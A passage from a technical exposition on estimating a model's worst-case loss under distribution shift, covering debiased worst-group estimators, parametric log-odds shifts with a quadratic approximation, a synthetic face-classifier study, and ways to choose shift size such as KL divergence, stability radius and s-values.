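The theory also assumes that m varies continuously near the cutoff, but in the patient table the cutoff falls among the 640 healthy untested patients, who all have the same value of m. Suppose the fitted value for this group is 7% instead of 5%, so the cutoff is also 7%. If the estimator selects only patients above the cutoff, it gives 20.0%. If it also selects those at the cutoff, it selects every patient and gives 17.4%. In both cases, the error in the fit directly affects the estimate.

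Subbaswamy and colleagues break the tie randomly by adding a small random number to each m̂ before computing the cutoff. The estimator then selects 140 of the 640 patients and uses their actual losses, which brings the estimate back to 19.4% on average. If the random numbers lie between 0 and ε, the procedure raises the true worst-case loss by at most ε. They used an ε of 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point.

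#### Guarantees for samples of a given size

The results so far describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. Li and colleagues also prove bounds on the error at a given sample size. One bound grows with the complexity of the class of models from which the analyst chooses m̂, which makes it little use for large neural networks. Another avoids this by using the held-out performance of m̂. It is the sum of three terms: how much worse m̂ predicts held-out losses than the best model in its class, how far that best model is from the true m, and a term that shrinks like n^(−1/4). An analyst can bound the first term from the data, but not the second. The paper also gives a version for losses with no upper limit, provided extreme values are rare enough.

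All of these bounds are loose and proportional to 1/a. Suppose that a = 0.5 and the mean squared error of m̂ on held-out losses is 0.0025 above the best achievable, which corresponds to an error of about five percentage points in estimating m. The first part of the held-out bound alone then allows an error of 20 percentage points in the worst-case loss. The bounds are more useful as evidence that the method converges than as error margins.

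Li and colleagues also ran a simulation with five normally distributed inputs. The rule that determines the correct label reverses when the first input is in its top 5%, so a model that suits most of the population tends to fail there. With the first input as S and a = 0.3, the true worst-case hinge loss is 0.647. (Hinge loss also penalises correct answers that the model gives with a small margin.) They drew 40 samples at each of nine sizes from 1,000 to 256,000. They used half of each sample to fit m with boosted decision trees and the other half for evaluation. The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew.

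This is an easy test, since m depends on a single variable. The paper also labels the simulated estimator with its symbol for the uncorrected version, so the experiment may not test the correction. It doesn't report how often the confidence intervals contained the true value.

### The dispute over the 2021 estimator

Li and colleagues use a slightly different estimator from the one above. They have no fixed variables, so there is a single cutoff. They select cases using q̂ from the other folds, but for the first two terms of the score they find the best cutoff again on the held-out fold. Subbaswamy and colleagues use q̂ for both purposes.

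In the 2024 version of their paper, Li and colleagues say that the 2021 estimator "does not appear debiased". They argue that the 2021 formula treats the cutoff q as a separate unknown, so it needs to be insensitive to errors in q as well as in m. They consider the 2021 paper's proof of this insensitivity incorrect, partly because it cites Danskin's theorem, a rule for differentiating the result of an optimisation, although the formula contains no optimisation. Both papers draw on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which estimates the worst average effect of a treatment over all subpopulations of a given size. Li and colleagues say that the 2021 paper misapplies that work.

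No one seems to have published a reply to the criticism. Subbaswamy and colleagues last revised their preprint in March 2021, before the criticism appeared, and their paper's conference page had no erratum as of December 2025.

The central claim is simple enough to check directly. Neither paper contains the following calculation. When a case is selected, (m̂ − q̂)₊ equals m̂ − q̂, and otherwise it is zero. The fitted loss therefore cancels out of the 2021 score, which becomes

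score = q̂ + (1/a) · ĥ · (ℓ − q̂)

Now suppose m̂ is correct and consider a small error in the cutoff. At a given value of F, the expected score is q + (1/a) · E[(m − q)₊ | F]. Raising q by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also lowers the second term by 1/a times the amount for every case above the cutoff. The derivative is

1 − P(m > q | F) / a

The true cutoff q minimises this expression. A share a of the cases lies above it, so the derivative with respect to q is zero there, and the formula needs no extra correction for q.

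Next, suppose the cutoff is correct and m̂ has a small error. In the simplified score, m̂ only determines which cases are selected, so the expected score changes only if some cases cross the cutoff. Those cases have a true m close to q, so including or excluding them makes little difference. If the error in m̂ halves, about half as many cases cross and each matters at most half as much, so the total effect falls to about a quarter. The derivative with respect to the error in m̂ is therefore also zero.

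For example, suppose each percentage point of m near the cutoff contains 1% of the population. If m̂ is wrong by up to two points, at most 4% of cases can cross the cutoff, and all of them have an m within two points of the cutoff. With a = 0.5, the expected score changes by at most 0.16 points, while the uncorrected estimate could be wrong by two points.

By this calculation, the 2021 estimator is debiased with respect to both m and q, and the criticism of it is mistaken. Kallus offers independent support, since his score has the same form, he also treats the cutoff as a separate unknown, and he states that the score is insensitive to small errors in the cutoff.

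The two estimators also give nearly the same answers. If q̂ selects exactly a share a of the held-out cases at each value of F, both reduce to the mean actual loss of the selected cases. In the simplified 2021 score, the terms in q̂ add up to zero, because selected cases contribute q̂ − q̂/a and the others contribute q̂, so only that mean remains. In Li and colleagues' estimator, the first part becomes the average of m̂ over the selected cases, and the correction replaces m̂ with the actual loss.

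When q̂ doesn't select exactly the intended share of a fold, the 2021 figure is slightly higher for the same fits. For instance, if q̂ selects 52% of a fold instead of 50% and is one percentage point from the fold's own best cutoff, the two figures differ by at most 0.04 points.

Li and colleagues' criticism of the proof is better founded. The proof treats ĥ as if it changed gradually between the true selection and the fitted one, when each case is either in or out. It still arrives at the correct derivative, zero, but a valid confidence interval also requires the remaining error to be small compared with the sampling error. For that step, Subbaswamy and colleagues borrow two lemmas from Jeong and Namkoong, whose problem has no fixed variables, and apply them to a cutoff that varies with F. They assume that m has a positive density at the cutoff for almost every value of F. The crossing argument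 above also needs a single upper limit on the density near the cutoff that holds for all values of F. Otherwise, a small error in m̂ could move a large number of cases across the cutoff.

Kallus's theorem covers a single cutoff, so it supports the intervals when F is empty. These papers contain no complete proof for the case with fixed variables, such as a shift in testing with disease held fixed. If F takes only a few values, an analyst can avoid the problem by estimating the worst-case loss separately at each value and averaging the results, weighting each by that value's share of the original population.

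### Errors from selecting the wrong group

Debiasing protects against small errors in the fit. When the errors are large, the estimator may select the wrong people, and no correction can fix that, because a correction only measures the model's loss on the people selected.

If the selection keeps a share a at every value of F, such mistakes can only lower the estimate, apart from sampling error. The corrected estimate is then the average loss of a group that the search was allowed to choose, and the worst-case loss is the highest average among all such groups.

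The linear regression from earlier shows how large the effect can be. It wrongly ranks tested sick patients above untested ones. The table assumes that held-out patients have the true error rates and that the estimator breaks ties at random.

| What can shift | Retained share | Average of m̂ in the selected group | Corrected estimate | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and testing | 0.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
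| Testing only | 0.5 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 18.4% |
| Disease and testing | 0.06 | 25.8% | 10.0% | 60.0% |

In the second row, the group of 500 must contain 100 sick patients, and the regression selects 100 tested patients and none of the 60 untested ones. The corrected estimate is barely above the model's average error of 12.2%, so the model appears almost unaffected by changes in testing. The 95% interval is about 9.5% to 15.3% and excludes the true value. It accounts for chance variation in the losses of the selected patients, but not for having selected the wrong patients.

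Memorising leads to the same result once the analyst uses cross-fitting. Memorising some patients' admission times doesn't help a model select among other patients, so the more it relies on admission times, the closer its selection is to random. The corrected estimate then falls towards 12.2%, compared with 24.4% without the correction.

Kallus proves the equivalent result for treatment effects. Even when the fitted effects are wrong, the group selected from them gives a valid one-sided bound, because the worst-affected group of the same size must do at least as badly on average. He applies this to job-search counselling in France, where a hypothetical switch from privately to publicly run programmes would raise re-employment by an estimated 1.2 percentage points on average. Using only a linear regression for the effects, he finds, at 90% confidence, a group of about 56% of job seekers for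 whom the average effect is negative. Apart from sampling error, a poor regression could have led him to understate this harm but not to overstate it.

The guarantee holds only if the selection contains the right share of cases. If m̂ is accurate but the cutoff is not, the estimate is too high instead, as the dual form implies. That mistake is easier to catch, because the analyst can count how many held-out cases were selected at different values of F.

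A high corrected estimate with a reasonably narrow interval is therefore strong evidence of a weakness, because the analyst has found a group of the stated size and measured the model's losses on it. A low estimate could mean that the model is robust, or that m̂ failed to identify the people on whom the model does badly.

In the last row of the table, the estimate of 10.0% is below the average error of 12.2%, which is impossible for a true worst case. The same check can't show whether the 12.4% in the second row is too low. One safeguard is to report the record-level figure alongside the estimate as an upper bound, since it doesn't depend on m̂. For the second row, the analyst could then conclude only that the worst-case error is between about 12.4% and 24.4%, subject to sampling error. Fitting m in several different ways can raise the lower end of this range. Each fit selects its own group,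 and the group with the highest held-out loss gives the best lower bound, although that loss will be somewhat too high if the analyst has picked the group from many.

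## Searching over changes in the rates of named variables

An accurately estimated worst-case loss can correspond to a hospital that could not exist. In the patient table, with disease fixed and a retained share of a = 0.2, the worst group consists of 40 untested sick patients, with 24 errors, and 160 tested healthy patients, with 40 errors. The total is 64 errors in 200 patients, or 32%. For this group to occur, clinicians would have to test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no hospital does.

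Thams and colleagues raise this objection to the worst-group method of Subbaswamy and colleagues. In their simulated example, half of the patients are sick, and clinicians test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A model that uses the test order and the test result is right for 75% of patients. If the worst group retains any share of patients below 27%, all of its healthy patients are again tested and none of its sick patients are, and the model's accuracy falls to 16%. An analyst who asked about the worst fifth of patients, a seemingly moderate request, would get such a group.

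The cause is the cap on weights. When a = 0.2, any kind of case can become up to five times as common, so tested patients can go from a fifth of healthy patients to all of them. The search covers every possible testing policy when a is no larger than either the share of healthy patients who are tested (20% in the patient table) or the share of sick patients who are not (30%).

A larger retained share avoids the absurd result. At a = 0.5, the worst group has tests for 40% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, which is bad practice but imaginable. But the analyst can't control the kind of change by changing a. For example, she can't use a to express a belief that hospitals differ mainly in how many tests they order, and only a little in how well they choose whom to test. In both examples, the search moves tests from the sick to the healthy.

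### Shifting the log-odds

Thams and colleagues instead use parametric shifts, which describe a change in the population with a few numbers, each of which changes the rate or mean of a named variable. The analyst chooses which numbers to include and how far they may move, then searches for the combination that most degrades the model.

For a yes-or-no variable, the numbers are changes in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Clinicians in the table test 70% of the sick, which means odds of 2.33 and log-odds of 0.85. They test 20% of the healthy, for odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39. Adding a number δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^δ:

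new rate = odds · e^δ / (1 + odds · e^δ)

This formula always produces a rate between 0 and 1. More importantly, it lets one limit on δ serve for several variables with very different rates. Thams and colleagues compare two events with probabilities of 0.01% and 60%. Adding ten percentage points to both would make the second somewhat more common and the first a thousand times more common. On the log-odds scale, a shift that raises 60% to 70% raises 0.01% to only about 0.016%.

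Researchers who study treatment effects have separately considered the same shift. In *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, Kennedy (2017) asks what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment were multiplied by a factor δ (e^δ in the notation used here). With a factor of 1.5, a patient with a 50% chance of treatment would have a 60% chance, and one with a 5% chance would have a 7.3% chance. Researchers more often ask what would happen if everyone were treated, which can include people who had a 1% chance of treatment. Kennedy argues that small changes in the odds are closer to what happens when physicians or judges gradually change their habits, but concedes that these shifts are better for describing how outcomes vary than for recommending a policy.

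A probability of exactly 0 or 1 doesn't change, however large the factor. *Incremental causal effects* (2021), a review of this work, counts that as an advantage because the analysis never needs cases that the data lack. But it also means the search can't cover a hospital that tests a kind of patient the first hospital never tested.

### The general definition

Thams and colleagues require the shifting variable to follow a conditional exponential family. In the notation used here, this means that its distribution has the form

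P(S | F) = g(S) · exp(η(F) · T(S) − k(η(F)))

T(S) is the quantity whose average the shift will move, and η(F), the natural parameter, controls how large that average is for cases with a given F. The function g sets the basic shape of the distribution, and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no variable, T(S) is S, η(F) is the log-odds, and k(η) = log(1 + e^η). Any variable with a finite number of categories fits this form, whatever its relation to F. The form restricts counts and continuous variables more, but it includes the Poisson distribution for counts and the normal and gamma distributions for continuous variables.

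A parametric shift replaces η(F) with η(F) + r(F; δ), where r is a function chosen by the analyst that equals 0 when δ is 0. With r = δ, the log-odds of testing change by the same amount for everyone. With one δ for the sick and another for the healthy, their testing rates can change separately. The analyst could also let the change depend on age, or multiply η(F) by 1 + δ.

*Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024) describes the continuous version, which multiplies the density by e^(δS) and rescales it. For a normal distribution, this moves the mean by δ times the variance. Thams and colleagues explain why that can be sensible. If a measurement has a variance of 1 in one group and 0.001 in another, moving both means by 1 shifts the first group by one standard deviation and the second by about 32. Scaling the shift by the variance keeps the second group's change small.

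Dividing the new distribution by the old one gives the weight of each case:

weight = exp(r(F; δ) · T(S)) · exp(k(η(F)) − k(η(F) + r(F; δ)))

For example, if the log-odds of testing rise by 0.83 among the healthy, a tested healthy patient has a weight of e^0.83 × 1.25 / (1 + 0.25 × e^0.83), or about 1.82, and an untested one has a weight of 0.79. Both factors in the formula are positive, so the old and new populations have the same support.

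Several variables can shift at once, in which case their weights multiply. Each variable has its own set F, which may include other variables that shift. For instance, age could shift and also belong to the set F for testing, because it affects who gets a test. That set is then fixed only in the sense that the shift in testing doesn't alter it.

As with worst groups, F must contain the confounders for the shift to represent a change of policy. The function r can also depend on recorded variables that didn't influence S in the original population, as long as S doesn't affect them. An analyst could use this to study a hospital where clinicians have begun to consider a patient's insurance when they order tests.

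### Why the reweighted loss is hard to maximise

For any one δ, the analyst can estimate the loss by reweighting. Thams and colleagues call this importance sampling, the usual name for reweighting in simulation work. They see two problems with having an optimiser search for the worst δ by comparing these estimates across different values.

The loss can have several peaks as a function of δ. An ordinary optimiser climbs from its starting point and may stop at a lower one. Finding the highest peak of a function with no special structure is NP-hard in general, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

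The other problem is noise. Thams and colleagues show that, for a simple loss, if an input is normally distributed with variance 1 and a shift moves its mean by δ, the variance of the reweighted estimate grows roughly like e^(δ²). By their formulas, this variance is about 11 times that of the approximation they propose at δ = 2, and more than 800 times at δ = 3. An optimiser makes this worse because it selects shifts with high estimates, and it will find them where the noise is greatest.

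A single yes-or-no variable causes much less trouble. The weight of a healthy tested patient can't exceed 5 however far the log-odds move, because a weight of 5 already corresponds to every healthy patient being tested. In a simulation with shifted test orders, the reweighted estimates stayed very close to the true loss even for large shifts. But the weights from many such variables multiply, so a few cases can end up with most of the total weight.

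Another option is to generate new cases instead of reweighting old ones. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) fits a causal model to an entire dataset, multiplies chosen coefficients by 1 + δ and samples synthetic records from the altered model. This needs no weights, but the answer depends on a model of every variable, whereas Thams and colleagues need to model only the variables that shift. The causal model uses linear equations (with a logistic version for categories) and assumes no hidden common causes.

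### A second-order approximation

They solve this by approximating the loss near δ = 0 with a quadratic function whose coefficients come from the original, unweighted data.

Start with the simplest shift, r = δ. The loss under the shift is the average of weight × ℓ, where ℓ is the loss of a single case. At δ = 0 every weight is 1. As δ moves away from 0, a case's weight rises if its T(S) is above average for its value of F and falls if it is below. Write

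ε = T(S) − E[T(S) | F]

for this difference. It is also the exact derivative of the weight at δ = 0, because the derivative of k is the mean of T(S). The second derivative of the weight there is ε² minus the variance of T(S) given F. Multiplying each derivative by the loss and averaging gives

gradient = E[ℓ · ε] = E[cov(ℓ, T(S) | F)]

Hessian = E[ℓ · (ε² − var(T(S) | F))] = E[cov(ℓ, ε² | F)]

loss under the shift ≈ E[ℓ] + δ · gradient + ½ · δ² · Hessian

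The gradient is the slope of the loss, and the Hessian measures how that slope changes. Both are conditional covariances. If the model makes more errors on tested patients than on untested patients with the same F, the covariance between loss and testing is positive, and testing more patients raises the error.

When δ has several components, the gradient becomes a vector g, the Hessian becomes a matrix H, and the approximation is E[ℓ] + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ. If each value of F has its own δ, each entry of g is the covariance at that value times the share of cases that have it. The diagonal of H follows the same rule, and its other entries are 0. If two variables shift, H also has an entry for the pair, E[ℓ · ε₁ · ε₂], which is large when errors are concentrated in cases where both variables are unusual in the same direction.

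When F contains many variables, the analyst fits one regression that predicts the loss from F and another that predicts T(S) from F. The gradient is the average product of their residuals. Small errors in both regressions bias the gradient only by the average product of those errors, a protection similar to the debiased estimator's. Thams and colleagues fit the regressions on the same cases they average over, though they mention that one could use a separate sample.

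### The worst shift in the patient table

Suppose the log-odds of testing shift by δ₁ for the sick and δ₂ for the healthy. Among the sick, 70% are tested, and the error rate is 10% with a test and 60% without, so the covariance between error and testing is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.60) = −0.105. The sick are a fifth of all patients, so the first entry of the gradient is 0.2 × (−0.105) = −0.021. Among the healthy, 20% are tested, and the error rate is 25% with a test and 5% without, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.032. The healthy are four-fifths of all patients, so the second entry is 0.8 × 0.032 = 0.0256.

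For the Hessian, ε² is 0.09 for a tested sick patient and 0.49 for an untested one. Multiplying −0.105 by the difference of −0.40, and then by 0.2, gives 0.0084. For the healthy, ε² is 0.64 with a test and 0.04 without, which gives 0.0154. The approximate error rate is

0.122 − 0.021 · δ₁ + 0.0256 · δ₂ + ½ · (0.0084 · δ₁² + 0.0154 · δ₂²)

The analyst now needs a limit on the shift. Suppose its length, √(δ₁² + δ₂²), may be at most 1 (the next section discusses how to choose such a bound). Maximising a quadratic function inside a circle or sphere is known as the trust-region problem. It is an unusual case because the function may curve upwards, as it does here, and yet fast algorithms are guaranteed to find the best point. When the best point lies on the boundary, it satisfies

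(λI − H) δ = g

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of H. One adjusts λ until δ has the permitted length. In the table λ is about 0.0462, so

δ₁ = −0.021 / (0.0462 − 0.0084) ≈ −0.56

δ₂ = 0.0256 / (0.0462 − 0.0154) ≈ 0.83

The testing rate falls from 70% to 57% among sick patients and rises from 20% to 36% among healthy ones. The approximate error rate is 16.2%, and the exact rate, calculated by putting the new testing rates into the table, is 16.1%. The share of tested patients who are sick falls from 47% to 28%, so a test order is a much weaker sign of illness.

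No weight in the new population exceeds 1.82, so the worst-group search at a = 0.5 also considered this shift, and the shift's error is lower than the 18.4% which that search found. The bound includes the shift to Westbrook, which tests half of the sick and has a shift length of 0.85, but not the shift to Eastfield, which tests half of the healthy and has a shift length of 1.39.

An analyst who believes that hospitals differ only in how much they test can use a single δ for everyone. With δ between −1 and 1, the worst error rate is 13.8%, at δ = 1. At δ = −1, the error rises only to 12.7%. So a hospital that orders many more tests for everyone is a small risk for this model, and most of the danger comes from ordering tests less selectively.

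Thams and colleagues similarly narrow the allowed shifts in their own example, through an imagined conversation with medical experts. With no limit on the two shifts, accuracy falls to 16%, the same as in the worst group, and again all of the healthy and none of the sick are tested. The parametric form alone therefore doesn't rule out absurd shifts. They next allow any overall change in testing but limit the extra change for the sick to 1 on the log-odds scale. In the worst case, the hospital then tests nobody and accuracy is 50%. Finally, they allow only a common change that lowers the overall testing rate by at most 20 percentage points, and the worst accuracy is 69%.

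A bound can also affect which of two models looks better. In another simulation, Thams and colleagues compare a model that uses age, the test order and the test result with one that uses only age. The age-only model's loss doesn't depend on how clinicians order tests, so its worst loss would be lower if testing could change without limit. But the full model has a lower loss over a wide range of testing rates, and its worst loss is lower when the common log-odds shift is at most 1.5. A developer who expects moderate changes would do better to keep the test information.

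### How far to trust the approximation

A quadratic curve is accurate near its starting point but can be inaccurate further away. The table below repeats the calculation with larger shifts for the 1,000 patients.

| Greatest length allowed | Approximate error rate | Exact error rate under the shift it finds | True worst error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 20.7% | 20.8% |
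| 3 | 28.2% | 24.7% | 25.0% |

At length 3 the approximation overstates the error by 3.5 points, but the shift it finds is almost as harmful as the true worst one. At length 4 the approximation gives an error of 36%, though no testing policy can push the error above 32%. The exact loss levels off as testing rates approach 0 or 1, but the quadratic approximation keeps rising.

Thams and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error for a shift in one variable with r = δ. The bound is essentially half the squared length of the shift times the largest change in the Hessian as the shift grows from zero to its full size. For the common shift of 1 in the patient table, the Hessian changes from 0.0238 to 0.0159, so the bound is about 0.4 percentage points, while the actual error is about 0.01 points. The bound is hard to use in practice because the Hessian at any nonzero shift is a covariance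 in a shifted population, and estimating it requires the reweighting that the approximation was meant to avoid.

The approximation is exact if the variables follow a linear model with normal noise and the loss is the squared error of a linear predictor, because the loss is then a quadratic function of a shift in the mean. It is also exact for a mean shift in an input when the predictor is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It is least accurate when the model's error in one region is a poor guide to its error in the region where the cases are moving. It can also underestimate the shifted loss, as it did in a simulation with a nonlinear model.

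### The face-image study

Thams and colleagues tested the search on a classifier that labels faces as male or female, a task that is common in research on bias but that they say they don't endorse. Checking a predicted drop in accuracy requires data from the shifted population, so they used synthetic images. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as glasses and baldness. They then drew sets of attributes from a causal model whose probabilities they had set, and generated a face from each set. To create a shifted population, they changed the probabilities and generated more faces.

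The classifier was a standard image network with its last layer retrained on 12,000 of these faces, and its only input was the image. Eight attributes could shift: youth, glasses, baldness, moustache, smiling, lipstick, an open mouth and narrow eyes. The proportion of men and women stayed the same. Each attribute had a separate log-odds shift for every combination of the attributes that influence it, such as one for baldness among older women and another for baldness among young men. These 31 shifts formed a vector whose length could be at most 2.

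The researchers drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 faces each. On each set they searched for the worst shift twice, once with the quadratic approximation and once by minimising the reweighted accuracy with a standard optimiser. They then generated faces from both shifted populations and measured the model's true accuracy on them.

The classifier's original accuracy was 91.2%. It averaged 87.4% under the shifts from the quadratic search and 88.9% under those from the reweighted search. The quadratic search found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the reweighted search. Its predictions differed from the true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for the reweighted search.

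A drop of 3.8 points is modest, but when the researchers compared a typical shift from the quadratic search with 400 random shifts of the same length, none of the random ones lowered accuracy as much. The shift from the search raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%, lowered it among young men from 37.8% to 21.4%, and made lipstick less common among women. The classifier had evidently learned to rely on baldness and lipstick.

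Reweighting did badly because it was used to search for shifts. When the researchers used it only to evaluate the shifts that the quadratic method had found, it was as accurate as the quadratic estimate. They suggest that the optimiser overfits, choosing shifts whose estimated accuracy is low by chance. This is easy to believe, since the optimiser had 31 numbers to adjust and about 88 misclassified faces per validation set to give more weight to.

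They repeated the study with longer shifts. All figures in this table are average accuracies.

| Greatest length allowed | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate of the same shift | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
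| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The quadratic search finds worse shifts than the reweighted search up to a length of 6, but the reweighted search finds worse ones at 8 and 10. The reweighted search's estimates of their effect are very inaccurate at those lengths. At length 10, it predicts an accuracy of 13% when the true accuracy is about 60%. For the shifts that the quadratic search finds, the quadratic and reweighted estimates are about equally accurate at lengths 2 and 4. At longer lengths, finding the shift with the quadratic approximation and then estimating its effect by reweighting is more reliable. The reweighted estimates for these shifts are off by at most 2.3 points on average at every length, and they err on the pessimistic side.

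The formula for the weights in the paper's appendix is correct only for attributes that a face has. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the code, because the reweighted estimates in the fourth column are close to the true values.

It is less clear how well these results carry over to real photographs. The researchers wrote the causal model, so they knew which attributes influenced each other. They also used the same generator for both populations, so they knew that the relation between attributes and images was the same in both. Real photographs from another country would differ in lighting, cameras and many other ways that the eight attributes don't describe.

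### Limits that Thams and colleagues state

Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the relevant variables to be recorded, and that it can model changes in how attributes occur together but not changes in what images look like for a given set of attributes. The shifting variables must also follow an exponential family distribution, a restriction that matters mainly for continuous variables.

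Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss can be too low if the analyst's chosen shifts leave out an important real change. In the patient table, an analyst who allowed only a common change in testing, of up to 1 in either direction, would report a worst error of 13.8%, but Westbrook's error is 14.2%, even though its testing rate for the sick has moved by less than 1. A worst-group search can't miss a change in this way, because it can combine the values of S and F in any pattern the cap allows. Thams and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, and it makes sense to run both when the analyst is unsure what form a change might take.

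They add that a model with a low worst-case error can still have other faults. For example, a model for medical images might depend on a patient's race, which could be objectionable even if no small shift would reduce its accuracy much.

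## Deciding how large a shift to consider

Every search described so far needs a limit on the size of the shift, and that limit can't be determined from the evaluation set. In the patient table, with disease and testing free to shift, the worst-case error is 13.0% if the worst group must contain 90% of patients, 19.4% for half, 35.5% for a fifth and 60% for 6%. All four figures are correct, so a developer could quote 13.0% and a critic 60%. The choice of size therefore needs a reason that other people can check.

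### Groups that the model must serve

Li and colleagues suggest setting the retained share, a, to the proportion of the population in the smallest group that the model has to serve well. With the warfarin data, for example, a hospital might want accurate doses for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the patients, so a = 0.05. The search then covers every group of that size, including groups that nobody specified in advance.

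Basing the shift size on the size of a group suits a guarantee for people who are already in the population. It is less useful for predicting performance at another hospital, because a group's size doesn't measure how much hospitals differ. A group that makes up 5% of patients at one hospital may make up 8% at the next, but it is very unlikely to make up all of them.

### Differences already seen between sites or years

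For a forecast, past differences are a better guide. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, propose measuring the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between existing datasets of the kind one wants to generalise across, such as datasets from different countries or experimental batches. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the weight, taken over the shifted population:

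KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(v) · log[Q(v) / P(v)]

It is 0 when the two populations are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose the analyst has records from the two other hospitals in the running example. Westbrook, which tests fewer of its sick patients, has a divergence of 0.017 nats from the first hospital. Eastfield, which tests more of its healthy patients, has a divergence of 0.179 nats. To cover both, the analyst needs a retained share of 0.4 for a worst-group search, or a bound of 1.4 on the length of the shift for a parametric search.

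Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann add that some variables may differ much more than others. For instance, two national surveys might have similar age distributions but very different incomes. An analyst can therefore set a separate shift size for each variable.

Two or three sites are a poor sample of the places where a model might be used, and the next site may be more unusual, so the divergence measured between them may be too small. Sampling noise can make it too large. If an analyst sorts patients into 100 equally common categories and compares samples of 1,000 from two identical populations, the estimated divergence will average about 0.1 nats instead of zero.

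### Starting from an acceptable loss

An analyst can instead fix the highest acceptable loss, L, and solve for the smallest shift that reaches it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that engineers can judge a tolerable error or monetary cost much more easily than a tolerable divergence. They compare this approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers asked how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain away the association, and found the required strength implausible.

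For worst groups, the solution is the threshold retained share, which Li and colleagues define as the smallest a at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. A small threshold means that the loss is acceptable even on small groups.

Take a limit of 20% for the patient table, with disease and testing free to shift. The 360 patients outside the largest group account for 90 errors, and any others the worst group needs have an error rate of 5%. For a of at least 0.36, the worst-case error is therefore

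0.05 + 0.072 / a

This equals 0.20 when a = 0.48. If a group is chosen by disease and testing and contains at least 48% of the patients, its error rate is at most 20%.

With only 1,000 patients, this threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the worst-case error includes 20% at every retained share from about 0.37 to 0.60. A cautious developer would claim only that groups with at least 60% of the patients are safe.

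### The stability radius and the exponential tilt

The threshold share measures a shift by its largest weight. Namkoong and colleagues measure it by KL divergence instead, which gives the stability radius:

stability radius = smallest KL(Q‖P) such that the average of m under Q is at least L

Finding it looks like a search over all possible populations, but the solution has a simple form. For any number t ≥ 0, define a tilted population by

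Q_t(v) = P(v) · exp(t · m(v)) / M(t), where M(t) = E[exp(t · m)]

This gives more weight to kinds of case with a higher conditional loss, and dividing by M(t) makes the shares add up to 1. Now take any population Q whose average loss is at least L. Writing Q/P as (Q/Q_t) · (Q_t/P) inside the logarithm gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q_t) + t · (average of m under Q) − log M(t) ≥ t · L − log M(t)

The inequality holds because a divergence is never negative. So for any t, no acceptable Q can be closer to P than t · L − log M(t). If t makes the average loss of Q_t exactly L, then Q_t achieves this bound. The smallest harmful shift is therefore an exponential tilt. The stability radius is the maximum of t · L − log M(t) over t, so computing it requires searching over only one number.

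For the patient table and a 20% limit, t is about 2.57, so each extra ten percentage points of conditional loss multiplies a patient's weight by about 1.29. The table compares the tilted population with the worst group at the threshold share.

| Group | Error rate | Original share | Weight in the tilt | Share after the tilt | Share of the worst group, a = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, untested | 60% | 6% | 3.13 | 18.8% | 12.5% |
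| Healthy, tested | 25% | 16% | 1.27 | 20.4% | 33.3% |
| Sick, tested | 10% | 14% | 0.87 | 12.1% | 29.2% |
| Healthy, untested | 5% | 64% | 0.76 | 48.7% | 25.0% |

The stability radius is about 0.113 nats. The tilted population and the worst group both have an error rate of 20%. The tilt triples the share of untested sick patients, which the worst group can't do because its weights are capped at 2.08. The worst group changes the other shares much more, and its divergence is 0.32 nats. A model can therefore look safer on one measure than on the other.

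A shift smaller than the radius can't raise the error above 20%, provided that m(S,F) stays the same. A larger shift may still be harmless. Eastfield's divergence of 0.179 nats is well beyond the radius of 0.113, yet its error is 17.0%, because its extra tests went to healthy patients and its share of untested sick patients is no higher.

### The s-value, for all variables and for one

*The s-value* puts the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. In that paper, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) ask how small a shift could change the sign of a statistical result, such as the slope of a regression. To apply this to evaluation, let the result be L minus the average loss, which changes sign when the loss passes the limit. Then

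s-value = exp(−stability radius) = minimum over t of E[exp(t · (m − L))]

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. For the patient table, the s-value is about 0.89. Namkoong and colleagues describe a link between the s-value and the theory of rare events. If we draw k patients at random from the original population, the probability that their conditional losses average 20% or more is at most the s-value to the power k. For 20 patients, this bound is about 10%.

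Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define a version for one variable at a time, which puts that variable in S and leaves F empty. They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give the same regression slope and p-value but look very different when plotted. The first is a noisy straight line, and its slope has an s-value of 0.465 when everything can shift and 0 when only the input can. The second is a curve, so the fitted slope depends on which inputs are common, and its s-value is 0.63 in both cases.

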